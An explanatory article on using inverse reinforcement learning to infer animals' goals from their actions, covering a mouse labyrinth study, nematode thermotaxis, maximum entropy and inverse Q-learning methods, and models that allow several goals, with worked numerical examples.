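# Inferring animals' latent goals with inverse reinforcement learning, and what this shows about learning goals from observed actions

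## What does it mean to infer an animal's goals?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring the goals of an agent (a person, animal or machine) from its actions. Given a sequence of situations and the action the agent took in each, the observer looks for a goal that would make those actions sensible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a computer program is given a numerical reward and learns by trial and error how to collect as much of it as possible. IRL is called inverse because it works backwards from the behaviour to the reward.

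A thirsty mouse is in a dark maze where one dead end has a water spout and the only exit leads to a cage with food and bedding. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) recorded mice in a maze like this in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, and their recordings have become the usual test for models for inferring an animal's goals. Sometimes a mouse runs straight to the spout or straight to the exit, but for long stretches it does neither. From the path alone, the straight runs seem easy to interpret, since the mouse appears to want water and later to want to go home. The wandering is harder to interpret, because a mouse that is looking for something may leave much the same path as one that is just following its turning habits.

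### The maze as a decision problem

Researchers usually describe the mouse's problem as a Markov decision process, a standard way of representing a series of linked choices. A *state* is the agent's current situation, here the junction or dead end where the mouse stands. An *action* is something the mouse can do there. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, allowed up to four: stay, go left, go right or reverse. The model also includes the probability of each next state after each action. In a maze these probabilities are nearly trivial, since a mouse that turns left arrives at whatever lies to the left. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the mouse got there.

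A *reward function* attaches a number to each state, or to each state and action together. A simple one for a thirsty mouse puts 1 at the spout and 0 everywhere else. A *policy* is the probability of each action in each state, so it describes behaviour and makes no mention of reward. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for being further off: a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. With these parts one can define the *long-run value* of a state s under a policy:

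V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

Here r is the reward function, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is an average over all random outcomes. The long-run value of an action has the same form, except that the agent takes that action first and then follows the policy.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the mouse stands at the central junction, six steps from the spout, and the only reward is a single drink worth 1. With γ = 0.9, going straight there has a value of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. A wrong turn adds two steps, one out and one back, so turning the wrong way first has a value of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. With γ = 0.5, the two values shrink to about 0.016 and 0.004. If a mouse favours the better action more strongly when the gap in value is larger, an observer who assumes the lower discount factor must infer a much larger reward at the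 spout to explain the same reliable turn. The inferred reward therefore depends partly on the observer's other assumptions.

Reinforcement learning starts with a complete decision process, including its reward function, and looks for a good policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the inverse problem as finding the reward function that best explains a set of *records*, given the rest of the decision process. Each record is a sequence of states and actions from one agent.

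The usual reason to infer a reward function, and not just a policy, is that the reward function remains useful after changes that make the policy useless. An observer can estimate the mouse's policy by counting its turns, but if an experimenter opened a shortcut to the spout, the old turning probabilities would be out of date at once. A reward at the spout would still predict that the mouse would use the shortcut once it had found it. Economists infer preferences from choices for the same reason. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data hold little evidence on what a lower tax would do. Economists who had estimated car owners' preferences could still simulate the lower tax.

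### What "goal" means here

In this setting, a *goal* is a reward function that is active for some stretch of behaviour. Ashwood and colleagues use the term "goal maps" for functions that assign an amount of reward to every place in the maze. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use "intention" for a hidden label that picks out which of several reward functions applies at each step. Neither term implies that the mouse has a plan in mind or consciously wants anything.

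A claim about an animal's goals needs more support than a reward function that reproduces its behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always construct a reward function that fits perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. This works for any policy, including that of something with no wants.

An animal's actions also depend on what it believes. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a theoretical paper on attributing goals and beliefs to a process from the outside, contrasts this task with IRL, which generally takes information about the environment as given and infers only the reward. Inferring an agent's whole mental state from its policy would be much harder, and probably infeasible in practice. But inferring only the reward can be misleading in the maze, where a mouse that badly wants water but has not yet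 found any can walk just like a mouse that does not care about water.

### Where the idea came from

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, introduced the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. According to Arora and Doshi, one use Russell had in mind was building computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify by hand. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for the problem, with two applications in mind, teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations and "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system". They also identified a difficulty that the field still faces, that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) illustrates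 this difficulty with an experimental psychologist trying to understand a mouse's motivations.

The best-known successes of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) came from engineering. Arora and Doshi describe how researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used the result to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference model that Google Maps researchers estimated from 110 million trips. One fixed goal is a fair approximation in such work, since a pilot demonstrating a manoeuvre is trying to do one thing. Ashwood and colleagues suggest that the assumption of a fixed goal is a plausible reason why neuroscientists made so little use of IRL. One of the exceptions, a study of how nematode worms navigate by temperature, also assumed a fixed reward.

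### The labyrinth experiment

Rosenberg and colleagues built their maze as a branching tree. A corridor leads from the entrance to a junction, each branch leads to another junction, and the corridors end after six levels of branching. The maze has 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 nodes in all, with no loops. It is as symmetrical as the builders could make it, so junctions at the same level have the same shape. One dead end had a water port that released a small drop when a mouse poked its nose in, then gave no more water for 90 seconds.

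Each mouse had access to the maze for seven hours of its first night, alone and in darkness, while an infrared camera filmed from below. Nobody trained or handled it, and it could move freely between cage and maze. Ten mice had gone without water for up to a day beforehand and could drink only from the port. Another ten had water in the cage, and their port was off. The researchers excluded one of these because it barely entered the maze. They reduced each mouse's movements to the sequence of nodes it visited, and the median mouse made about 16,000 steps between nodes. IRL researchers divided these sequences in different ways. Sheng and colleagues, following an earlier model, used 238 records of 500 steps each from the thirsty mice.

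The original analysis sorted the time in the maze into three modes by simple rules, without IRL. A direct path to the water counted as "drink", a direct path to the exit as "leave", and everything else as "explore". Exploring took up 84% of maze time for the thirsty mice and 95% for the others. After a drink, the thirsty mice went on to explore about 90% of the time, even late in the night, when they knew the way to the water well.

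After only about ten drinks, the mice could usually make the six correct turns from the entrance to the water, each a choice among three options. In at least five of the ten thirsty mice, some of the improvement was sudden. One mouse found the port after 75 seconds. Its rate of drinking rose fivefold at 1,380 seconds, and at 2,070 seconds it began taking long direct paths to the water from distant parts of the maze about five times as often. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "sudden insight". Reddy (2022), in *A reinforcement-based mechanism for discontinuous learning*, later proposed a reinforcement learning explanation for such jumps and, according to Ashwood and colleagues, also fitted a fixed reward function to these mice.

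These jumps affect what we can infer about a mouse's goals from its path. In an IRL model that assumes the mouse already knows the maze, only the reward can change to account for a jump, so a gain in knowledge may appear as a stronger desire for water. On their first trip into the maze, most mice went all the way to a dead end and then took a direct path out, usually one that had little in common with their way in. They ran directly home from the start but directly to water only after practice, which is better evidence of what the mice knew than of what they wanted. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) have since studied mice in a reconfigurable three-dimensional labyrinth, in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*. Their modelling suggests that much of the learning happens before the first reward, while the animal builds a model of its surroundings.

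Mice explored the maze more efficiently than a random walker would. To reach half of the dead ends, one typical mouse needed 76 visits to dead ends, counting repeats. A walker with perfect memory would need 32, and one choosing at random would need about 140. Rosenberg and colleagues found that a few local habits account for most of the mice's efficiency. The mice tend to continue through a junction rather than double back, to alternate left and right turns, and, with a milder preference, to take a side branch rather than go straight on. A simulated walker with these habits, and no memory beyond its last move, reached about 87% of the real animals' efficiency, so efficient exploration need not mean that a mouse remembers where it has been and is seeking out new places.

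The same habits produce what looks very much like a preference for certain places. Mice without a water reward visited the outer dead ends 2.2 times as often as the inner ones. The simulated walker did so 1.97 times as often, although it has no built-in preference for any place. An IRL model with a separate reward for every node could fit this pattern by placing reward around the edge of the maze. It would predict the visits well enough, but the inferred goal could still be an artefact of how mice turn corners.

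Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how predictable the mice were, which gives later models a baseline. On direct runs to the water or the exit, the next step was fully predictable. During exploration, a mouse at a junction has three ways to go, which amounts to 1.59 bits of uncertainty if nothing else is known. The best models reduced this to about 1.24 bits, using a history of around four nodes on average. This means they gave the turn the mouse took a geometric mean probability of about 42%, compared with 33% for guessing. These models only counted which turns tended to follow which recent paths, without representing any goals.

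### Why one fixed goal is a doubtful assumption

Suppose a mouse passes through a junction between the exit and the water a hundred times on direct runs, fifty towards the water and fifty towards the exit. If the state is just the node, one fixed reward function gives one policy for that junction, and the policy that best fits these runs gives each direction a probability of one half. This makes the mouse look indecisive, even though it knew where it was going on each run.

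Ashwood and colleagues name thirst, satiety, fatigue and curiosity among the things that could change how much an animal values a reward over a night. The water port is an especially clear example of the first two. A thirsty mouse values the port highly just before a drink, but afterwards the port gives no water for 90 seconds and the mouse usually wanders off. The model treats the mouse at the port as being in the same state before and after the drink.

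Curiosity is harder to characterize. The mice that had water in their cage still spent 44% of the night in the maze, almost as much as the thirsty ones, so something other than water was drawing them in. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that patrolling the maze is rewarding in itself, but this reward does not seem to work like thirst. Mice re-entered the maze at the highest rate soon after returning to their cage, and that rate fell by a factor of four over the first minute. If exploring satisfied a need that then built up again, the rate should have been lowest just after they came out.

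None of this proves that the mouse switches between separate goals. One could keep a single reward function and add more to the state, such as the time since the last drink or the direction the mouse came from. Knowing the direction would already help at the imaginary junction, because mice mostly keep going forwards. But the observer would have to know in advance which parts of the past matter, and cameras don't record thirst or boredom. The alternative is to use a model with several goals and infer from the records what they are and when each was active.

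Researchers can measure how much the extra goals help by testing a model's predictions on behaviour not used to fit it. A separate question is what more accurate predictions prove about the animal's goals. The answer directly affects attempts to learn people's values, or an AI system's goals, from their choices.

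## How is a single goal recovered from actions?

Most methods for inferring a single reward function start with a guess and repeatedly correct it. The observer works out how an agent with the guessed reward function would behave, compares this with the observed actions, and adjusts the guess. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) sets out the standard version of this loop.

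### From a guessed reward to a prediction

Suppose the observer has guessed a reward r(s, a) for every state s and action a. The next step is to compute the long-run value of each action, Q(s, a), and of each state, V(s):

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over possible next states s′

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over the actions a available in s

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, γ is the discount factor, and log is the natural logarithm. The first line defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The second line combines the values of the available actions into a value for the state. Together they make up the *soft Bellman equation*.

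The ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of a state equal to the value of its best action. As Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, the soft version always gives a higher value, by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Two equally good actions add log 2, or about 0.69, so having options raises a state's value. Since V appears on both sides of the soft equation, a computer solves it by starting from arbitrary values and applying the equation repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, so with γ = 0.9 a hundred passes reduce it more than 30,000-fold.

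The values then give a prediction, through a *softmax policy* (also called a Boltzmann policy):

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), summing over all actions b available in s

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. An action worth 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and one worth 3 more is about 20 times as likely. If the observer assumed instead that a mouse always takes its best action, one wrong turn could rule out every reward function except trivial ones, such as zero reward everywhere.

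The randomness can be interpreted in two ways. In the usual IRL account, the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable, which Gleave and Toyer treat as a way of modelling mistakes. In the economists' account, the agent always picks the best action, but each action's reward includes a random part that the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust show that the two accounts lead to the same values and choice probabilities, and Kang adds that they cannot be distinguished using any number of recorded choices. A softmax policy that fits a mouse's choices well therefore does not show that the mouse makes mistakes.

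The observer scores the guess by its *log-likelihood*, the log of the probability that the policy gives to the actions in the record:

L = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ), summing over the steps t of the record

L is never positive, and a score nearer zero is better. To improve it, the observer compares how often the agent did something with how often the current guess predicts it. If a mouse visited the spout 40 times and the model predicts 25 visits, the observer raises its estimate of the reward there. With discounting, later visits count for less in both totals. After each small adjustment, the observer must recompute all the values, because changing the reward at the spout changes the value of every junction on the way to it.

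### A hundred choices at a fork

Suppose a mouse comes to one fork 100 times and goes left 70 times, right 20 times and back 10 times. To keep the arithmetic simple, each trip ends right after the choice, so the value of each action is just its reward. The first guess is that all three rewards are zero, which predicts that the mouse makes each choice a third of the time, or about 33.3 times. The mouse actually went left 36.7 more times than predicted, right 13.3 fewer times and back 23.3 fewer times. Multiplying these differences by a step size of 0.01 gives the first adjustment to the rewards.

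| Stage | Rewards (left, right, back) | Predicted choices | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | −109.9 |
| After one adjustment | 0.37, −0.13, −0.23 | 46%, 28%, 25% | −92.8 |
| After many adjustments | 1.07, −0.19, −0.88 | 70%, 20%, 10% | −80.2 |

At a single fork there is a shortcut. Taking logs of the softmax formula for two actions and subtracting gives

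Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)

Going left is therefore worth 1.25 more than going right (log(0.70/0.20)) and 1.95 more than going back (log(0.70/0.10)). The choices at the fork reveal only these differences, because adding the same number, such as 5, to all three values would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

Turning values into rewards takes further assumptions. Suppose that left and right are corridors without side turnings, and that whatever the mouse wants lies five steps further on. With γ = 0.9, the reward at the end of the left corridor must exceed the one on the right by 1.25/0.9⁵, or about 2.1, to produce the same hundred choices. Kang summarises that behaviour shows which actions look better in a given state, but not how much of their appeal comes from immediate reward and how much from later rewards. This is one source of the non-uniqueness that Ng and Russell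 noticed.

### Maximum entropy IRL

The loop grew out of an earlier idea, which was to look for a reward whose policy reproduces certain averages in the record, such as the miles of motorway in a taxi driver's typical trip. But many policies reproduce the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing between them. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the averages, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is least committed to any particular path. That distribution has a simple form:

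P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

Here f lists how much of each feature the path contains, θ lists the reward per unit of each feature, and θ · f is the path's total reward. Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. When every action has only one possible outcome, this is the same model as the soft Bellman equation with a softmax policy, and the score has no local maximum below the global one where the search for θ could get stuck.

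Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS devices recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. Each state was one of more than 300,000 road segments. A path had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The team fitted one reward function to a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route.

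An alternative model that applied a softmax to ordinary Bellman values reached 77.3%. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. The alternative gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each, because it divides the probability evenly at the first fork regardless of how many routes lie beyond it. The soft Bellman equation avoids this by adding log 2 to the value at the second fork.

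The 2008 method is less suitable when actions have uncertain outcomes. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can take a long but safe path or a shortcut that may end badly. If the prize is large enough, the 2008 formula makes it very probable that the agent takes the shortcut and succeeds, as if the agent could choose the outcome. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by measuring the entropy of each action given only what the agent has seen so far. This gives the form of the soft Bellman equation shown here, which averages over next states.

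To use either version, the observer must already know where each action leads, and with what probability. For taxis this knowledge is the road map, and for mice it is the plan of the maze. The observer also has to choose the features. The 2008 approach is still in use. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the paths of visitors in a museum's ceramics gallery, with a new formula for computing reward from the distances to 13 exhibits.

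### Solving for the reward directly

Recomputing every value after each adjustment is slow. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, avoid it with a method called *inverse action-value iteration*. It starts from the rule that worked at the fork, that differences in value equal differences in log-probability, and replaces each value with an immediate reward plus a discounted future. For each action, the observer first computes a number from quantities already known:

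η(s, a) = log π(a | s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and π(a | s) is now the observed frequency of the action. If there are n actions, the reward for each must satisfy

r(s, a) = η(s, a) + [1/(n − 1)] Σ [r(s, b) − η(s, b)], summing over the other actions b

This gives n linear equations for the n unknown rewards in a state. They hold exactly when r and η differ by the same constant for every action. The imaginary fork has no future, so the η values are the logs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The smallest solution, which makes the rewards add up to zero, is 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88, matching the loop's result.

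The calculation begins at the states where a record ends, whose future value is zero, and works backwards. If the agent can return to earlier states, as a mouse can, the states have no clear order, so the computer repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. Kalweit and colleagues write that the method can recover the true reward, but in their own proof the equations leave one constant undetermined in each state. The method guarantees only a reward function that reproduces the observed action frequencies.

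The formula for η uses a maximum, so the modelled agent oddly values the future as if it will act perfectly from the next step on, even though it chooses its current action somewhat randomly. The rival model that Ziebart and colleagues tested on taxi routes makes the same assumption.

Inverse action-value iteration requires the transition probabilities and the probability of every action in every state. A second algorithm in the same paper, *inverse Q-learning*, requires neither in advance. It goes through the record one step at a time, counts actions to estimate their probabilities, and updates its estimates of the reward and the values from the state that followed each action.

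Kalweit and colleagues compared the methods in a simulated 32-by-32 grid, where 30% of moves went in a random direction. They measured how much long-run reward an agent would lose by following the policy learned from the inferred reward instead of the true policy. With 1.7 million recorded moves, the loss was 0.09 for inverse action-value iteration, which took under 2 minutes to compute; 1.47 for inverse Q-learning, which took 21 minutes; and 11.58 for maximum entropy IRL, which took 8 hours.

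The gain in speed is convincing, but the accuracy test was set up in a way that favoured the new methods. The simulated agent chose its actions by exactly the rule the new methods assume, and the version of maximum entropy IRL in the test could only represent rewards as weighted sums of features. With 256 records or fewer, a maximum entropy method using a neural network did better, because it could apply what it learned in one square to similar squares.

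Animal records are often sparse in the same way. If a mouse has passed a junction ten times, one more or one fewer right turn can change the inferred reward a lot. If it has never turned right there, the log of the observed frequency is minus infinity. Kalweit and colleagues deal with this by adding a tiny number to zero probabilities, so the strength of the inferred dislike depends on the number they choose.

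### What worms want from temperature

In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018), Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to infer the strategy of a freely moving animal with IRL. They studied *C. elegans*, a tiny nematode worm that remembers the temperature at which it grew up. When placed on a surface that is warm at one end and cool at the other, worms raised with food at 20°C return to that temperature, while worms that starved at 20°C avoid it.

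In each experiment, the researchers put 80 to 150 worms in the middle of a 14 cm by 10 cm agar plate and let them crawl freely for an hour. The temperature changed by about 0.45°C per centimetre across the plate. The middle was at 17, 20 or 23°C, so that fed worms would have reason to move somewhere warmer, stay put or move somewhere cooler, respectively. A camera took about 13 pictures a second, and software tracked each worm and calculated the temperature it felt at every moment.

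Yamaguchi and colleagues described a worm's state by two numbers, the current temperature and how fast it was rising or falling. They left out the worm's position because a worm cannot know where it is on the plate. They included the rate of change because earlier work had shown that the two heat-sensing AFD neurons respond to it.

Their model has no separate actions. The worm would drift from state to state if it did nothing, and it can push these drifts towards states it values, at a cost. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

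π(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) exp v(s′) / Σ p(y | s) exp v(y), summing over all possible next states y

Here v is the long-run value of a state, and p(s′ | s) is the probability of the move without any effort from the worm. The policy is a softmax weighted by these passive probabilities. To model passive movement, the researchers assumed that a worm keeps moving roughly as it was, with random disturbances. They then looked for the values that made the recorded movements most probable, with a penalty for values that differed sharply between neighbouring states. The reward can be calculated from these values, but the researchers drew most of their conclusions from a map of exp v, which they call the *desirability* of each state.

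For fed worms, desirability was highest at a steady 20°C. These worms favoured warming below 20°C and cooling above it, which Yamaguchi and colleagues call directed migration. They also favoured a steady temperature whatever it was, which matches their known habit of crawling along lines of equal temperature. For starved worms, desirability dipped at 20°C. They still favoured a steady temperature but no longer showed directed migration, so they seemed to be escaping by using the temperature alone and not its rate of change.

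The researchers then genetically killed particular neurons. Worms without the ASI neurons, which sense chemicals, or the AWC neurons, which sense temperature, behaved normally and gave much the same map as intact worms. Worms without the AFD neurons crawled towards the cold. Their map showed desirability rising steadily as the temperature fell, and directed migration had disappeared.

The model was fitted to the movements of cold-seeking worms, so the finding that they appear to value cold is not very informative. The loss of directed migration is better evidence, because one would expect it after removing neurons that signal the rate of temperature change. But the model assumes that every worm senses both the temperature and its rate of change, so a worm that cannot sense the change will look like one that is indifferent to it.

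Other checks support parts of the account. On data the researchers had kept out of the fitting, both numbers together predicted fed worms' movements better than temperature alone. Simulated worms following the inferred strategy gathered around 20°C. The researchers also scrambled the temperature records 1,000 times, keeping their general rhythm, and found that both patterns were stronger in the real data than chance would explain. That rules out aimless crawling, but not other kinds of strategy. The model missed the worms' occasional sharp turns because most of the data came from long, nearly straight runs.

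Hunger changed what the worms seemed to want, but the model didn't have to detect this change because the researchers knew which worms had starved and fitted one fixed reward function to each group. If a fed worm grew hungry during its hour on a plate without food, the group's average would have hidden any change in its preferences.

### When two goals are mixed

Nobody can sort the mouse's hundred visits to the fork in this way. Suppose that 60 of them came on runs to the water, with 57 turns to the left, 2 to the right and 1 back. The other 40 came during exploration, with 13 to the left, 18 to the right and 9 back. The totals are still 70, 20 and 10, so fitting a single goal still gives left a value 1.25 higher than right, a mild preference for the left. But the difference was 3.35 on the water runs and −0.33 during exploration, a slight preference for the right, so the single-goal estimate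 is wrong for all hundred visits.

A single reward function fitted over a whole maze can also mispredict behavior. Suppose it puts some reward at the spout and some at the exit, to represent a mouse that wants both. A mouse with that reward function would tend to go to whichever was closer. It would rarely leave the spout to go home, though real mice often do.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, simulated a traveller that moved on a small grid and either headed for the far corner or gave up and returned to the start. Both maximum causal entropy IRL and inverse action-value iteration predicted its moves less well than models of the same kind that allowed two goals.

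At the imaginary fork, knowing which goal was active on each visit would raise the best possible log-likelihood from −80.2 to −56.2.

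## How are records with different goals told apart?

Recordings rarely come with labels showing which goal was active. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) treat the goal behind each record as a hidden label and infer the labels and the reward functions together. Their example is a driver who wants to get to the store safely one day and is rushing to a meeting the next. Each drive is one record with one goal, and the observer assumes only that there are at most K goals in all.

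### The mixture likelihood

In this *mixture model*, each goal k has its own reward function, which gives a softmax policy πₖ just as in the single-goal case. Each goal also has a share ρₖ, the fraction of records that come from it, and the shares add up to 1. The probability of the actions in record i is

P(record i) = Σ ρₖ Π πₖ(aₜ | sₜ), summing over the K goals and multiplying over the steps t of the record

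The product is the probability of the actions if goal k was active throughout. The full model's log-likelihood is the sum of log P over all records.

Suppose a mouse at some fork goes left with probability 0.9 under a "water" policy and 0.2 under a "home" policy, and otherwise goes right. In one record, the mouse passes the fork three times and goes left, left, right. The likelihood of these turns is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 under "water" and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 under "home". If the two goals are equally common, the probability of "water" is 0.081/(0.081 + 0.032), or 0.72. If four records in five were trips home, it would be only 0.39. Longer records are much more decisive because every turn multiplies the odds. With equally common goals, thirty turns in the same proportions would raise the probability of "water" above 0.999.

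This calculation needs the two policies, which the observer doesn't have yet. The observer could easily fit them if the records were already labeled by goal, but the policies are what would make those labels easy to find.

### Alternating between labels and rewards

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues get around this with expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts from random rewards and shares and then alternates between two steps. The E-step computes the probability that record i came from goal k:

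zᵢₖ = ρₖ Π πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) / P(record i)

This is the calculation that gave 0.72. The M-step then uses these probabilities as weights. The new share of goal k is the average of zᵢₖ over all records, and its new reward function is the one that maximises

Σ zᵢₖ Σ log πₖ(aₜ | sₜ), summing over the records i and over the steps t of each

This is the single-goal log-likelihood, except that a record with weight 0.72 counts as 0.72 of a record. The M-step is therefore K ordinary IRL problems, which almost any single-goal method can solve.

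Suppose the observer has two more records from the same fork, one with three left turns and one with three right turns.

| Record | Likelihood under "water" | Likelihood under "home" | Probability of "water" | Same, one round later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left, right | 0.081 | 0.032 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| left, left, left | 0.729 | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.996 |
| right, right, right | 0.001 | 0.512 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

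The weights for "water" add up to 1.71 records out of three, so its share rises from 0.50 to 0.57. With the same weights, the records contain 5.12 turns, 4.40 of them to the left, so the new "water" policy goes left 86% of the time. The same calculation for "home" gives 15%. If each trip ends right after the choice, as at the earlier fork, going left is now worth 1.8 more than going right under "water" and 1.7 less under "home".

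Each round of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged. Here, EM ends up assigning the first record entirely to "water", and the "home" policy never goes left. This is an extreme conclusion to draw from one record of three turns, and EM cannot moderate it with so little data.

### Puddles and traffic

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tried the method on 12 records of travellers crossing a five-by-five grid with puddles. Five records came from a traveller who walked around the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The method sorted the clear cases correctly. It gave one ambiguous path a 0.3 probability of belonging to the puddle-avoider, though the path came from the other traveller. The researchers had allowed five goals, and EM returned two distinct policies and three copies of them. The researchers then worked out by hand which goal belonged to which traveller.

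In their second test, a person drove a simulated car along a busy highway in four styles. In the "safe" style, for example, the driver avoided both collisions and the roadside, while in the "nasty" style the driver hit every car and was willing to leave the road. EM clustered these records, with six goals allowed. The program was then given a new record in the "student" style, in which the driver avoids collisions but will go off the road, and had to drive the same way. It computed the probability of each goal for the new record, averaged the reward functions weighted by those probabilities, and planned for the average. Judged by the student's own reward function, it drove better than both a learner that used only the new record and one that pooled all the records as if they had a single goal.

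So pooling records is harmful when their goals differ. But the driver was acting out one assigned style per record, and the model's features (speed, collisions and visits off the road) covered everything that distinguished the styles. An animal may pursue several goals within one record, and the features may miss what distinguishes them.

EM for IRL is still in use. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), a dissertation, calls it a "foundational formulation" and cites its use to find subtypes of students using tutoring software. The dissertation also notes that the method handles only discrete states with a limited set of features.

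### When the number of goals is unknown

The observer has to choose K before running EM. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, avoid this choice by giving every record its own reward function instead of clustering the records. They assume that all the reward functions come from one shared distribution, which they also infer. The other records can then help the observer interpret a short, ambiguous one, but the method does not estimate how many goals there are. They suggest using it to interpret behavioural experiments with humans and animals. In simulations with one 50-step record per task, it lost less reward than a method that assumed one common reward function, and the common-reward method got slowly worse as the number of tasks grew.

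*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also gives each agent its own reward function, but builds all of them from a few shared components in different proportions. Fitting 128 agents this way was up to 13 times faster than fitting each one separately, because the most compute-intensive step depends on the number of components, not the number of agents. If some mice are just thirstier than others, this method may capture their differences better than clusters do. It still assumes that each agent's reward function stays fixed.

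Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, do sort records into clusters, with no upper limit on their number. They use a *Dirichlet process* prior, which assigns a probability to every possible grouping before looking at the behaviour. Given how the other records are grouped, the prior probabilities for the next one are

P(join cluster k) = nₖ / (M − 1 + α)

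P(start a new cluster) = α / (M − 1 + α)

Here M is the total number of records, nₖ is the number of other records in cluster k, and α is the *concentration parameter*, which the researcher chooses. Statisticians call this rule the Chinese restaurant process, after an imagined restaurant where customers prefer crowded tables but sometimes take an empty one.

Suppose that six other records belong to "water" and three to "home", and that α is 1. The record left, left, right then has a prior probability of 0.6 of belonging to "water", 0.3 of belonging to "home" and 0.1 of belonging to a new goal. Multiplying by the likelihoods gives 0.0486 for "water" and 0.0096 for "home". Under the new goal that best fits this record, the animal goes left two times in three, which gives a likelihood of 0.148 and a product of 0.0148. Even a new goal fitted to this record therefore has a probability of only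 about 20%, so establishing one takes more evidence than a single short record.

Choi and Kim's algorithm repeatedly proposes a new cluster for each record, accepts or rejects it according to how well the record fits, and then adjusts the rewards. They tested it on three simulated highway drivers, with three records from each. The algorithm found 3.1 to 3.3 clusters on average. The long-run reward lost by acting on the inferred goals was about 0.35, compared with 0.52 when every record was fitted separately and 4.53 for EM with the correct K of three. EM did far worse than not clustering at all because it often got stuck and merged drivers with different goals.

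Choi and Kim also collected three records from each of four players of the game *Mario Bros*. EM failed to group the records by player even after 100 restarts. The new algorithm did much better. Choi and Kim count one mistake, where the algorithm placed a coin collector's record with the expert player's records, but it also split another player's three records between two clusters.

### What the flexibility costs

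The number of goals inferred depends on α as well as the data. Before any behaviour is taken into account, the expected number of clusters among 238 records (the size of one of the mouse data sets) is about six with α = 1 and about 20 with α = 5. In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) varied α in a simulation with three true goals. Higher values produced more goals, and the inferred rewards were best with α between 0.5 and 1. They could identify that range only because they knew the true rewards, which are unknown for a mouse.

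Flexible models can also take a lot of computation, because they can always add another cluster and may create many tiny ones, each with its own IRL problem. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, combine the restaurant rule with EM and limit the work in two ways. They improve each reward by one small step per round instead of solving for it fully, and they resample the clusters so that unlikely ones disappear. Choi and Kim's algorithm is also flexible, but it converged faster than EM because it too avoids solving a full IRL problem for every cluster in every round.

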